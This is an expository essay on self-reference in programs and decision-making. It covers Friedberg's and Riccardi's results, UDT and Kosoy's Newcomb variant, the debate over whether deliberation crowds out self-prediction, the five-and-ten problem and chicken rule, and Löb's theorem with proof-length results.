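Some programming languages lack self-reference and still compute everything computable, as we would expect if self-reference is dispensable. In 1958 Richard Friedberg constructed a language with exactly one program for each computable function, including functions that give no output on some inputs. The recursion theorem fails in this language because there are tasks that no program can perform on its own text. One such task is to take a program's text and an input, and run the next program in a fixed list of all the language's programs on that input. A program that performed this task on its own text would behave just like the next program, but no two programs in the language behave alike.

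Every computable strategy has a program in Friedberg's language, so a player confined to it loses no strategies. This shows that a language can express every strategy without self-reference. But programmers lose a great deal, because no computable procedure can write a constant into a given program and no compiler can translate Python into the language. Kavvos calls all such systems pathological because each lacks either computable substitution or an interpreter. Since they lack these other tools too, they are weaker evidence of what self-reference itself contributes.

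In 1980 Gregory Riccardi, a student of Case, found a finer separation, between Kleene's recursion theorem and a version named after Hartley Rogers. Rogers's version says that for every computable way of altering programs, some program behaves the same before and after the alteration. If the alteration adds one to every output, for instance, a program that never outputs anything is unaffected. In ordinary programming languages the two versions are equivalent. Kleene's implies Rogers's because it lets us write a program that copies itself, applies the alteration to the copy, and runs the result. But Kavvos reports that Riccardi constructed systems in which Rogers's version holds and Kleene's fails. Rogers's version compares only behaviours, whereas Kleene's provides a program that can use its own text for any purpose, so the distinction between text and behaviour also arises in the theory of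 programming languages.

Royer (1987), in *A Connotational Theory of Program Structure*, uses a broad notion of control structure that covers methods of building a program from given programs or data. If-then-else is a familiar example. *Non-Obfuscated Unprovable Programs & Many Resultant Subtleties* (2016) defines it as a method that takes three programs and produces a fourth. The fourth runs the first program on its input, then runs the second on the same input if the output was not zero, and the third otherwise. Self-reference is another control structure, since it turns a task *p* into a program that performs *p* on its own text.

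Royer's theorem, which Case cites on his page *Machine Self-Reference*, concerns methods of building programs from other programs. Neither if-then-else nor self-reference yields the other, but together they yield all the remaining methods. A system without if-then-else may still contain a program for every function defined by cases, but it lacks an algorithm that assembles such a program from its three parts. Similarly, a system without self-reference in Royer's sense lacks an algorithm for getting from *p* to the corresponding self-referential program.

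Case and Moelius (2011) make a weaker assumption, that a self-referential program exists for every task but there may be no algorithm for finding it. They still describe such programs as having "usable self-knowledge". Under this assumption, if-then-else no longer completes the set of tools, and neither does any other control structure in which the behaviour of the parts determines the behaviour of the whole. They found structures that do complete it, but none is purely behavioural in this way. Some come so close that Case and Moelius call them "quasi-denotational".

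Case's side can conclude from this that self-reference is a separate ingredient of programming, which ordinary branching cannot replace. The deflationist can answer that these results are about constructing programs, and that a player who already has a finished program gains nothing from knowing how it was constructed. I think the deflationist is right about a player who only has to make moves. But in Case's games, player 2's move is to write a program, so a general method of constructing programs is useful to it.

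### Locating oneself by source code

Another argument, about Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory, holds that a player can go wrong by relying on its own text. A predictor called Omega puts $1,000 in an open box. It puts $1,000,000 in a closed box if it predicts that the player will take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty. Omega predicts the player's choice by simulating the player.

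Updateless decision theory (UDT) recommends the policy with the best expected result, given that the same policy applies everywhere the agent's program runs. The agent finds these places by using a quine to obtain its own source code and searching for that code in its model of the world. In Newcomb's problem, one of these places is Omega's simulation, so a UDT agent takes only the closed box and receives $1,000,000.

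Vanessa Kosoy's *Identity and quining in UDT* changes the problem so that Omega always simulates a UDT agent instead of the player. A UDT player still finds its own code inside Omega, so it takes only the closed box and gets $1,000,000. The simulated agent does the same, so the closed box is full whoever the player is, and an agent with a different program can take both boxes and get $1,001,000. The two problems look alike to a UDT player because Omega runs the same code in both, but they differ in what Omega would have run if the programmer had built another agent.

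Kosoy concludes that an agent should define itself by its origin as well as its source code, because the code alone gives too little information. Her agent works out which behaviour its precursor (its programmer or an earlier version of itself) would have done best to give it. The simplest form of this rule needs no quine, so an agent that cannot read its own code could follow it. But a powerful agent might infer that its precursor was likely to produce an agent that follows this rule. Its choice would then be correlated with Omega's simulation again, and it might go back to taking one box. To prevent this, Kosoy has the agent imagine that the precursor produced a bare table of inputs and outputs. Such tables are astronomically large for realistic agents, so she also proposes versions that search through programs under a time limit.

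One commenter objected that any algorithm fails in some world, such as one where a proton beam destroys every computer that starts to run it. Kosoy replied that the beam responds to the algorithm itself, whereas in her problem the payoff depends only on what the player decides. No decision theory can do best in every world that punishes particular algorithms, but one might do best in every world where the payoff depends only on decisions.

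Another objection concerns a version of Newcomb's problem in which Omega simulates whichever decision theory is correct. Kosoy holds that the correct agent would take both boxes and get only $1,000. The commenter thought that it should take only the closed box and get the million, since the simulated agent would do the same. Kosoy's answer depends on her standard of correctness, by which the correct agent is the one a rational programmer would choose to build. If the correct theory took one box, the closed box would be full, and the programmer would do better to build an agent that took both, so the theory would not be correct by her standard.

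Kosoy's example counts against an agent treating every copy of its source code as itself. It doesn't count against access to the code, since an agent could know its full source code and origin without treating every copy that way. The example does fit the deflationary view, because a one-line program that always takes both boxes wins Kosoy's problem, and one that always takes only the closed box wins Newcomb's. Neither program reads its own source code, but whoever writes it has to know in advance which problem the player will face.

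## The view that a deciding agent cannot know its own choice

A player can have its complete source code and still not know its next move. On the third view of self-knowledge, it cannot know that move while it is still deciding. When a diner is choosing between red and white wine, friends who know her habits may be 80% sure that she will order white. Some philosophers hold that she should not estimate that probability herself until she has made up her mind.

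Proponents of this view hold that predicting and deciding answer different questions. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) uses the example of losing. You can ask whether you will lose, or you can ask whether to lose, which you answer by looking for reasons for and against losing. Once you decide to lose, you also have a view about what will happen, but it rests on your reasons for acting.

### A weak thesis and a strong one

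The slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction" comes from the philosopher Isaac Levi. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out SELF-Prediction?*, separates two claims behind it. The weak thesis is that an agent who is choosing gives none of her options a probability of zero or one, and the strong thesis is that she gives them no probabilities at all. The diner violates the weak thesis if she is certain that she will have the white, and she violates the strong thesis even if she is only 80% sure. Both theses concern the choice she is making now, and Levi allows that she can predict what she will order next week.

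Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, defends both theses but rewords the weak one. The diner can be certain that she will order one of the two wines, and an event can have probability zero without being impossible. Levi instead requires that each option remain a "serious possibility", meaning that it is consistent with everything she fully believes.

The decision theorist Itzhak Gilboa took up the same issue in his 1994 paper "Can Free Choice Be Known?". According to Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Gilboa and the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn present the thesis mainly as a claim about models, namely that a model of a rational agent should contain no probabilities for the agent's own options. Spohn argued in 1977 that such probabilities play no part in the decision, because the agent picks the option she likes best, however likely she was to pick it.

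Game theory often relies on assumptions that conflict with the thesis. One is common knowledge of rationality: everyone is rational, everyone knows this, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A player who can work out the rational move then knows that he will make it, contrary to the weak thesis. Rabinowicz thinks that most of game theory could manage with the weaker assumption that each player believes the *other* players are rational. He is less sure about correlated equilibrium, a solution in which players coordinate through shared signals. Robert Aumann's argument for it assumes that each player has prior probabilities for every combination of moves, including his own.

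### Betting on one's own act

The best-known argument for the strong thesis starts from measuring belief by betting behavior. Suppose someone is equally willing to buy or sell, for 90 points, a bet that pays 200 points if it rains. Her betting rate is 90/200, or 0.45, and many decision theorists equate this rate with her probability for rain. The rate should stay the same if the price and the prize grow in proportion.

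Suppose someone offers the diner a bet that she will have the red. The white is worth 10 points to her and the red 6, so she would normally order the white. The prices and prizes below are from Rabinowicz's reconstruction of Spohn's argument.

| Bet on red | Price ÷ prize | Profit if she has red | Red with the bet | White without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay 10, win 15 | 2/3 | 5 | 11 | 10 |
| Pay 4, win 6 | 2/3 | 2 | 8 | 10 |

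She should take the larger bet and order the red, but refuse the smaller one and order the white. Both bets have the same ratio of price to prize, so no single betting rate explains her behaviour. The bet works like a discount on the red wine, and she accepts it when the discount is large enough. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, make the same point about the theory of Frank Ramsey, who founded this way of measuring belief in 1926. Offering an agent a gamble on her own act adds a fixed amount to the payoff of that act, so her response is not evidence of how likely she thinks the act is.

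Levi's version of the argument reaches a betting rate, but an unwelcome one:

1. The diner prefers white to red. Someone offers her a bet that pays 10 points if she has the white.
2. She can take the bet and order the white. At a price of 9 points she gains a point, and even at a price of 10 she loses nothing.
3. So she should pay any price up to 10, which makes her betting rate 1.
4. If betting rates are probabilities, she is certain that she will have the white.
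5. By the weak thesis, red is then no longer one of her options.
6. The same reasoning applies to every choice, so the only options left are those that the principles of rational choice permit. The principles never rule anything out.

Levi blames the assumption that the agent has probabilities for her options. He says such probabilities need not be incoherent, since the agent could accept principles of choice that never rule out an option. She could also keep probabilities that have no connection with betting, but he regards these as useless for deliberation.

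### Which premise the critics reject

Rabinowicz points out a gap in Spohn's argument. The diner should pay 10 points for the larger bet only if she is confident that she will then order the red. But if she were certain of this, she would violate the weak thesis. Rabinowicz repairs the argument by assuming only that she thinks she will probably order it. The offer then makes her more likely to order the red, so her response to it cannot measure how likely she was to order it before the offer. He accepts this conclusion but rejects the premise that probabilities are betting rates.

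He also rejects the move from Levi's second step to the third. Someone may be willing to do two things together without being willing to do one of them alone. A motorist behind a slow vehicle is willing to swerve and accelerate, but he won't accelerate if he doubts that he will swerve. The diner may be willing to order the white and pay 10 points for the bet, but unwilling to pay that for the bet considered by itself. Levi replies that she controls both choices and can choose the pair, so the motorist's kind of doubt does not arise. He thinks considering the bet by itself makes sense only if she is not deciding which wine to have.

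Levi's reply supports the price of 10 points, but it only assumes that this price measures a belief. Hájek rejects that assumption with another example. He is confident that he will fall asleep tonight, as he does every night. If he stood to win a million dollars for falling asleep, he would lie awake and his confidence would drop. Nobody would conclude from this that he assigns no probability to falling asleep on ordinary nights.

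Hájek also has an objection that doesn't depend on betting. Levi's conclusion that only permissible options are serious possibilities requires the agent to be certain that she will choose rationally. Hájek says that rational people can have some doubt about their own rationality. Even an agent who was certain of it might not have worked out which option is rational, so several options could remain possible for her until she had.

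Rabinowicz describes how probabilities for one's options could affect betting without changing the options' payoffs. The diner is asked to trade a bet that pays 10 points if she has the red. The price is 4 points, and she does not know whether she will buy or sell. The agreement gives her no reason to prefer either wine. Let *r* be her probability for having the red. The bet is worth 10*r* − 4 to a buyer and 4 − 10*r* to a seller. If she judges the agreement by its worst case, she accepts only when neither value is negative, which means *r* = 0.4. Rabinowicz admits that people rarely know so little about whether they will buy or sell, so this is a possible connection between probability and betting, not a practical test.

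Spohn's argument that an agent has no use for probabilities for her own options does not depend on betting. Rabinowicz answers that a useless probability would not need to disappear when deliberation starts, and that these probabilities do have a use, because an agent can save time by giving little thought to options she is very unlikely to choose. Hájek adds that an agent without probabilities for her options would also lack probabilities for events that depend on them. For example, a man who believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq would have no probability for her worrying while he is deciding whether to go.

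James Joyce, a defender of causal decision theory, rejects the premise that beliefs about one's own decisions need support from earlier evidence. Liu and Price report that he regards such beliefs as self-fulfilling. While the diner deliberates, her confidence that she will choose the white wine rises as it comes to look better. This confidence helps bring about the decision, so it is evidence for itself. Joyce thinks we need these beliefs to explain how deliberation causes action, but denies that they justify the action. He thinks it is always a fallacy to argue "I am likely to do this, so I should."

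### The defence by Liu and Price

Hájek also complains that on the strong thesis an agent's probabilities vanish when she begins to deliberate and reappear when she finishes, without any new evidence. Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, reply that such gaps are common. An airport arrivals board shows no time while its flaps are turning. A detective who was 75% sure at breakfast that the butler did it has no settled opinion while she thinks through something she learned at lunch. They see deliberation as another form of updating. This makes the gaps less alarming, but it doesn't show that a deliberating agent must have them. A faster mind might leave no gap, and some minds might be able to predict and deliberate at the same time.

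Their stronger argument comes from Richard Moran's work on self-knowledge. If someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you normally consider the weather, not your own psychology. Moran calls the question about belief "transparent" to the question about rain. Likewise, the question of what you will do is transparent to the question of what to do. Liu and Price imagine a guest-house owner asking a guest whether he will have toast, and then whether he *expects* to order toast today. While the guest is still deciding, he can answer the second question only by considering whether he wants toast.

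A phone in the guest's pocket could calculate from his past orders that he is 70% likely to have toast. Liu and Price don't count this as the guest's own probability, because the phone does not share responsibility for his decision. They accept that the guest and the phone together could form an "extended agent" to which the thesis does not apply. They also let an agent have probabilities based on her deliberation so far. Their thesis rules out only probabilities that she bases on evidence about herself, as an observer would.

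On this reading, Joyce nearly agrees with Hájek. His "evidential autonomy thesis" permits a deliberating agent to ignore evidence about what she is likely to do. Vavova similarly describes the view as a ban on taking such evidence into account. Hájek still disagrees, because he thinks the diner has better evidence than her friends. She knows her past choices, and she can feel a slight inclination towards the red before anyone else can detect it.

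### Death in Damascus

Self-prediction matters most in problems where somebody else has already acted on a prediction of what the agent will do. Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced this story to decision theory in 1978. A man in Damascus learns that Death will come for him tomorrow. He can stay or ride to Aleppo. Death predicts which city the man will be in, with 90% accuracy, and waits there. Suppose survival is worth 100 points and death 0, and the ride subtracts 16 points.

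Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, gives the formula that causal decision theory uses:

U(*A*) = the sum over all *K* of P(*K*) × u(*A*, *K*)

Each *K* is a hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend on his act. Here there are two, "Death is in Aleppo" and "Death is in Damascus". The formula contains no probability for going to Aleppo, but the man needs one to estimate where Death is. If he gives probability *p* to going to Aleppo himself, his probability that Death is there is 0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*), or 0.1 + 0.8*p*. So

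value of going = 100 × (0.9 − 0.8*p*) − 16 = 74 − 80*p*

value of staying = 100 × (0.1 + 0.8*p*) = 10 + 80*p*

| Probability *p* of going | Value of going | Value of staying |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 58 | 26 |
| 0.4 | 42 | 42 |
| 0.6 | 26 | 58 |
| 1 | −6 | 90 |

Whether the man expects to stay or to go, the other option looks better. Richard Jeffrey proposed that a rational agent should choose a *ratifiable* option, one that still looks best on the assumption that the agent will choose it. Neither staying nor going is ratifiable. In Newcomb's problem, only taking both boxes is ratifiable, because the open box adds $1,000 whichever choice the player is assumed to make.

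Brian Skyrms models deliberation as a process that can deal with such instability. As Hájek describes it, the agent starts with probabilities for her options and calculates their expected values. She then raises the probability of any option that is worth more than her present state of indecision, and repeats the calculation. Suppose the man follows a simple rule of this kind, changing *p* at each step by 1/320 of the difference between the value of going and the value of staying. If he starts at 0.8, he moves to 0.6, then to 0.5, 0.45 and 0.425, and closes in on 0.4. If he changes *p* by 1/80 of the difference instead, the steps are too large for him to settle, and he jumps between 0.8 and 0 for ever.

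At *p* = 0.4 both options are worth 42 points, so the man has no reason to change his probability. Frank Arntzenius treats this kind of stable state as the end of rational deliberation, even if the agent is still unsure what he will do. The weak thesis holds in this problem because certainty about either option makes the other look better. But the man can keep a probability of 0.4 while he deliberates and use it to compare his options, so the strong thesis fails.

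Levi would not accept this as a counterexample. He argues that Newcomb's problem is not a proper decision problem, because a probability for the predictor's forecast implies a probability for the player's choice. Here too, if the man thinks it 42% likely that Death is in Aleppo, then *p* has to be (0.42 − 0.1)/0.8, which is 0.4. Levi prefers to evaluate each option by the probabilities of its consequences given that option. If the man goes, he has a 10% chance of surviving, so going is worth 10 − 16 = −6 points. Staying is worth 10, so the man can conclude that he should stay without estimating *p*.

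So self-prediction affects the decision only if the man follows causal decision theory. A causal decision theorist will object that staying does nothing to bring Death to Damascus, and that once the man expects to stay he should think Aleppo much safer. Causal and evidential decision theory may also converge if the agent can observe its own deliberation closely. Huttegger argues in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* that in Newcomb's problem adequate deliberation can break the correlation between the player's choice and the contents of the boxes, although earlier models seemed to show that it couldn't.

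### A program that proves it should take the smaller sum

A program that reasons about its own source code can run into a related difficulty even when there is no predictor. In the five-and-ten problem, a program with access to its own source code and the rules of the game must take either 5 dollars or 10 dollars, and it keeps what it takes. To decide, it tries to prove a statement of the form "if I take 5, I get *x*, and if I take 10, I get *y*". It then takes 5 if *x* is larger than *y*, and 10 otherwise.

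In a proof system such as Peano arithmetic, "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so it is true whenever A is false. If the program takes 5, then both "if I take 10, I get 0" and "if I take 10, I get a million" are true. A spurious proof is a valid proof of a misleading sentence like these, which is true only because the agent does not take the action it describes.

Suppose the program has a list of sentences, one for each pair of payoffs. It goes down the list, looks for a proof of each sentence up to some fixed length, and acts on the first sentence that has one. Let the first sentence on the list be

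*P*: if I take 5, I get 5, and if I take 10, I get 0.

The proof system can then reason about the program as follows:

1. Suppose *P* has a proof within the length limit.
2. Then the program finds the proof and takes 5, because 5 is more than 0.
3. The rules pay 5 dollars for taking 5, so the first half of *P* is true.
4. The program does not take 10, so the second half of *P* is true as well.
5. Therefore, if *P* has a proof within the limit, *P* is true.
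6. By Löb's theorem, *P* has a proof.

The usual form of Löb's theorem puts no limit on the length of the proof, but a version for bounded proofs gives the same result when the limit is large enough. The program therefore finds a proof of *P* and takes 5 dollars. Everything it has proved is true, and it gets the 5 dollars it expected. Its mistake is to treat "if I take 10, I get 0" as information about what would happen if it took 10.

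### Changing the order of the search

The mistake depends on *P* being at the top of the list. The sentence "if I take 5, I get 5, and if I take 10, I get 10" follows in a few lines from the rules of the game, whereas the proof of *P* has to describe the program's own search. A program that searched all proofs from shortest to longest would probably find the proof of the actual payoffs first and take 10. This is not guaranteed in general, because when the rules are complicated, that proof may be longer than a spurious one.

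Another method is to search by payoff, starting with the highest. The program first looks for an action with a proof of "if I take this, I get 10". If it finds one within the limit, it takes that action. Otherwise, it tries the next-highest payoff. A spurious proof cannot mislead this program, because the program takes the action that the proof is about. If it found a proof of "if I take 5, I get 10", it would take 5 and get 5, and the proof system would have proved something false.

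This method has its own drawbacks. The programmer has to list all the possible payoffs in advance, and the program has to complete a search at each level before trying the next. The program also ignores any action whose payoff it can't prove, even one that is very likely to turn out well.

### Acting against proofs about one's own choice

A remedy called the chicken rule has the program first search for a proof that it will not take 5 or a proof that it will not take 10. If it finds one, it immediately takes the action that the proof rules out.

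Suppose that a program with this rule could prove "if I take 10, I get 0". The rules of the game also let it prove "if I take 10, I get 10". It cannot get both amounts, so the two sentences together prove that it will not take 10. The opening search would have found this proof, and the program would have taken 10, which would make the proved sentence false. If the proof system proves only truths, there is therefore no spurious proof for the program to find, and it takes the 10 dollars. (The opening search needs a slightly higher length limit than the later one, to allow for the extra steps.)

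The earlier argument for *P* now fails at step 2, because even if *P* has a proof, the program might take 10 because of the opening search. To rule this out, the proof system would have to prove that it never proves a falsehood about the program, and Gödel's results show that it cannot prove this kind of general claim about itself.

Under this rule, the program can't prove in advance what it will do. A proof that it will take 10 would also prove that it won't take 5, and the program would then take 5. An outsider who trusts the proof system can easily prove what the program will do. If the axioms are faulty, the program might prove that it won't do something disastrous, and the rule would then make it do it.

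The chicken rule can also create a new mistake. In a puzzle known as the troll bridge, an agent gets 10 points for crossing a bridge safely and 0 for staying put. If the agent crosses and its proof system is inconsistent, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent loses 10 points. Suppose the agent can prove that crossing leads to the explosion. It will then cross only if the chicken rule forces it to, which happens when it can also prove that it won't cross. In that case, its proof system is inconsistent and the bridge does explode. So if "crossing leads to the explosion" is provable, it is true. Löb's theorem again implies that the statement is provable, so the agent does not cross, even if its proof system is consistent and the bridge is safe.

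### Whether the two difficulties are the same

To choose between options, an agent has to evaluate some that it will not take, and certainty about its choice can make this impossible. Levi's weak thesis and the chicken rule both respond to this problem. Levi requires every option to remain consistent with what the agent fully believes, and the chicken rule ensures that every action remains consistent with what the program can prove within its search limit.

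Probability theory has a similar problem. The probability of getting 10 dollars given that I take 10 is usually defined as a fraction whose denominator is the probability that I take 10. If I am certain not to take 10, the numerator and denominator are both zero, so the fraction is undefined. The definition then gives no answer about the excluded action, whereas a proof system gives too many. Hájek avoids the problem by treating conditional probability as basic instead of defining it by the fraction. A program could similarly interpret "if I took 10" so that statements beginning that way aren't automatically true when it takes 5. The remedies above do not provide such an interpretation, and researchers have no generally accepted account of one.

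The strong thesis has no counterpart in the five-and-ten problem. An agent that gives probability 0.4 to taking 10 can use that probability without trouble, and the argument from betting plays no part in the program's mistake. Moran's idea of transparency doesn't apply easily either. The guest has to set aside what he expects to do while he considers whether he wants toast, but the program decides by proving things about itself.

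*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019), by the philosopher Amanda Askell, considers another claim, that if an agent is free to choose, it may sometimes be impossible to predict her choice, even with full information about her and her situation and even if she does not choose at random. The paper compares this claim with the halting problem. This could happen, for example, if the diner hears a forecast of her order and always orders the other wine. No forecast she hears can then be right, whoever makes it. Case's machine defeats a halting predictor in the same way, and a program with the chicken rule treats its own proofs similarly. Most deliberation does not work like this. A diner can hear that her friends expect her to order the white, agree with them, and order it.

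## Whether self-reference makes proofs shorter

Case says that self-reference makes proofs shorter as well as programs, and his proof that halting is undecidable is one of his examples. He means the proofs that mathematicians write for one another, where the recursion theorem saves a few lines each time they use it. Proof length can also be measured by counting the symbols a proof needs in a fixed proof system such as Peano arithmetic. By that measure, a proof can be enormously shorter if it uses reasoning about the system's own proofs.

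### Two proofs that halting is undecidable

Suppose that a program *H* takes a program text *t* and an input *x*, and always answers correctly whether *t* halts on *x*. The usual diagonal proof that *H* cannot exist has two steps:

1. Write a program *D* that, on input *t*, asks *H* whether *t* halts on *t*. If the answer is YES, *D* loops forever, and if it is NO, *D* halts.
2. Run *D* on its own text. Whatever *H* answers about *D* on input *D* is wrong.

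Case's proof replaces *D* with the self-copying machine from his halting game. On any input *x*, this program *e* runs *H* to check whether *e* halts on *x*, then does the opposite.

The two proofs are about equally long, but Case's is longer when written out in full. The mathematician has to supply *D* with its own text as input, whereas *e* obtains its own text without help. The recursion theorem, however, constructs *e* by forming *S*(*t*, *t*), and using *t* twice is the same trick that makes *D* work. Case's full proof therefore contains the idea of the diagonal proof as well as the substitution theorem.

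The longer proof gives a stronger conclusion. *D* shows only that *H* fails on one particular input, while *e* makes it fail on every input, including the empty one. Getting this from the diagonal proof requires writing inputs into programs, which the substitution theorem allows.

The recursion theorem starts to save length when mathematicians use it repeatedly. One example is the proof of Rice's theorem: if some programs have a given behavioural property and others lack it, no program can decide from a program's text whether that program has it. Suppose that *R* decides this, that program *a* has the property and that *b* lacks it. By the recursion theorem, there is a program *e* that obtains its own text, submits it to *R*, and then behaves like *b* if the answer is YES and like *a* if it is NO. *R* is therefore wrong about *e*, which completes the proof. A common alternative proof turns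 *R* into a program that decides halting, and has to consider separately whether a program that never halts has the property.

Still, anyone can remove the recursion theorem from such a proof by writing out its three-step construction wherever the proof uses it. This adds a few lines for each use, so the theorem shortens the proof in the way any good lemma does.

Yanofsky's *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* explains why the two proofs are so similar. Following the mathematician F. William Lawvere, Yanofsky starts with a table that has an entry *f*(*s*, *t*) for every pair of objects, and an operation α that changes every possible entry. The function *g*(*t*) = α(*f*(*t*, *t*)) then differs from each column *t* at position *t*, so it is not a column of the table. Different choices of *f* and α give the undecidability of halting, Russell's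 paradox and Cantor's theorem that a set has more subsets than members. The recursion theorem uses the same argument in reverse. For programs, the substitution theorem ensures that *g* is a column, so α must leave some entry unchanged.

Yanofsky also observes that the changes need not run along the diagonal, as long as each column has at least one. For example, *D* could read its input *x* backwards as a program text and ask *H* whether that program halts on *x*. If we give *D* its own text backwards, *H* is wrong again. Yanofsky asks whether self-reference plays a role if such variations work, and leaves the question open. In this example, though, *D* still receives its own text, merely reversed.

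### A sentence about the length of its own proofs

The length of a formal proof is the number of symbols in it. Counting lines would be misleading, because a three-line proof could have a line too long for any computer to store. Numbers appear in binary, so writing *n* takes about log *n* symbols.

The counterpart of the recursion theorem for sentences is the diagonal lemma. For every property *F* of sentences that Peano arithmetic can express, there is a sentence *C* such that Peano arithmetic proves "*C* is true if and only if *C* has property *F*". Take *F* to be the property of having no proof shorter than *n* symbols. The lemma gives a sentence *C*ₙ that amounts to

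"I have no proof shorter than *n*."

Yanofsky calls these Parikh sentences, after a 1971 paper by the logician Rohit Parikh, *Existence and Feasibility in Arithmetic*.

Any proof of *C*ₙ has at least *n* symbols. If there were a shorter one, checking it symbol by symbol within Peano arithmetic would prove that *C*ₙ has a proof with fewer than *n* symbols. Peano arithmetic would then both prove and refute *C*ₙ, so it would be inconsistent.

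A proof does exist. Since no text shorter than *n* proves *C*ₙ, Peano arithmetic can confirm this by going through all such texts, though their number grows exponentially with *n*. But it takes only a few lines to show that *C*ₙ is provable:

1. Suppose *C*ₙ has no proof of any length.
2. Then it has no proof shorter than *n*, so *C*ₙ is true.
3. A check of all texts shorter than *n* would confirm this, and a record of the check would be a proof of *C*ₙ.
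4. This contradicts the supposition, so *C*ₙ has a proof.

The argument describes the enormous check without carrying it out, so its length depends only on the number of digits in *n*. For *n* = 10^100, which has 333 binary digits, the argument is still manageable even in the notation of Peano arithmetic. Any proof of *C*ₙ itself would have more symbols than there are atoms in the observable universe.

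### Parikh's rule and Gödel's speed-up theorem

Someone who trusts Peano arithmetic can read the short argument and accept *C*ₙ. Within Peano arithmetic, this last step requires a long proof. Peano arithmetic does prove "if *C*ₙ is provable, then *C*ₙ is true", because it proves *C*ₙ. But any proof of this conditional must also have nearly *n* symbols, since adding the short argument to it gives a complete proof of *C*ₙ.

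Parikh considered adding the missing step to Peano arithmetic as a rule that lets us conclude *P* from a proof that *P* is provable in Peano arithmetic. If Peano arithmetic proves only truths, the rule adds no theorems, because anything Peano arithmetic proves to be provable has a proof. But the rule shortens some proofs enormously, including those of Parikh sentences.

We can estimate the saving by replacing *n* with *f*(*k*), where *f* is any computable function that Peano arithmetic can prove has a value for every input. For example, *f*(*k*) could be a tower of *k* twos, each the exponent of the one below. With the rule, the sentence "I have no proof shorter than *f*(*k*)" has a proof whose length is a constant plus a multiple of the number of digits in *k*, while without the rule every proof has at least *f*(*k*) symbols.

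The saving still has a computable limit. A program can list all proofs up to a given length that use the rule, then search for an ordinary proof of each theorem they prove. Every search succeeds because the rule adds no theorems. The longest ordinary proof found gives the limit for that length.

New axioms can shorten proofs even more. In 1936 Gödel compared arithmetic with stronger systems that also cover sets of numbers, sets of those sets, and so on. According to his speed-up theorem, each added level shortens some proofs by more than any given computable function. The same happens if we add to Peano arithmetic one axiom that it cannot prove, such as its own consistency.

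The argument uses sentences of the form "*A* or *B*". With *A* as an axiom, every such sentence follows in one step. Without it, Peano arithmetic proves "*A* or *B*" exactly when *B* follows from Peano arithmetic together with the denial of *A*. If some computable function limited how much longer proofs without *A* can be, a program could decide whether *B* follows from those assumptions by searching for a proof of "*A* or *B*" up to the limit. No program can decide this for every *B*, for much the same reason that no program can decide halting, so no such function exists.

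### The proof of Löb's theorem

By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true" only when it already proves *P*. The proof uses another self-referential sentence. Write □*X* for "*X* is provable in Peano arithmetic" and *X* → *Y* for "if *X*, then *Y*". The proof relies on three facts about provability:

- (a) If Peano arithmetic proves *X*, it also proves □*X*, because it can check the proof.
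- (b) It proves that if □(*X* → *Y*) and □*X*, then □*Y*, because joining the two proofs gives a proof of *Y*.
- (c) It proves □*X* → □□*X*, which is fact (a) stated inside the system.

Now the theorem follows:

1. Assume that Peano arithmetic proves □*P* → *P*.
2. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence *L* such that Peano arithmetic proves that *L* is equivalent to □*L* → *P*. In words, *L* amounts to "if I am provable, then *P*".
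3. By (a), Peano arithmetic proves that this equivalence is provable. So by (b) it proves □*L* → □(□*L* → *P*).
4. By (b) again, it proves that if □*L* and □□*L*, then □*P*.
5. By (c), □*L* already gives □□*L*. So Peano arithmetic proves □*L* → □*P*.
6. Together with the assumption in step 1, this gives □*L* → *P*.
7. By step 2, □*L* → *P* is equivalent to *L*. So Peano arithmetic proves *L*.
8. By (a), it proves □*L*.
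9. Steps 6 and 8 together prove *P*.

Yanofsky discusses a paradox with the same structure. Let *L* be the sentence "if I am true, then *P*". If *L* is true, then *P* follows. But that conditional is *L* itself, so *L* is true, and therefore *P* is true, whatever *P* is. The paradox does not arise in Peano arithmetic because Peano arithmetic cannot express "true" for all its own sentences. With "provable" in place of "true", the argument needs the extra assumption in step 1.

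The theorem also explains why Parikh's rule is weaker than the corresponding axioms. If we added □*P* → *P* as an axiom for every sentence *P*, the case where *P* is "0 = 1" would imply that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which Peano arithmetic cannot prove. So the axioms add theorems and shorten proofs by the larger amounts in Gödel's theorem. The rule, by contrast, applies only after we have proved □*P*.

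### Löb's theorem with a limit on proof length

A real program can search only for proofs up to some length. Let □ₖ*P* mean "*P* has a proof of at most *k* symbols". Löb's theorem fails if we replace □ with □ₖ for a fixed *k*, because Peano arithmetic proves □ₖ*P* → *P* for every sentence *P*, even a false one. If *P* has a proof within the limit, Peano arithmetic proves *P*, and the conditional follows. If not, Peano arithmetic proves that □ₖ*P* is false, since there are only finitely many texts of at most *k* symbols to check, and the conditional again follows.

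Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, avoids this problem by considering all values of *k* at once. Let *p*(*k*) be a statement about a number *k*, and let *f* be a computable function that grows fast enough. Suppose the proof system proves, in a single proof,

for every *k*, if *p*(*k*) has a proof of at most *f*(*k*) symbols, then *p*(*k*).

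Then there is a threshold above which *p*(*k*) holds for every *k*, and the system proves this too.

How fast *f* must grow depends on how long a proof the system needs to verify another proof. Let *E*(*n*) be a length sufficient for the system to prove that a given proof of *n* symbols exists. Then *f* must grow faster than *E* applied to any fixed multiple of log *k*. If *E*(*n*) is proportional to *n*, *f* must grow faster than log *k*.

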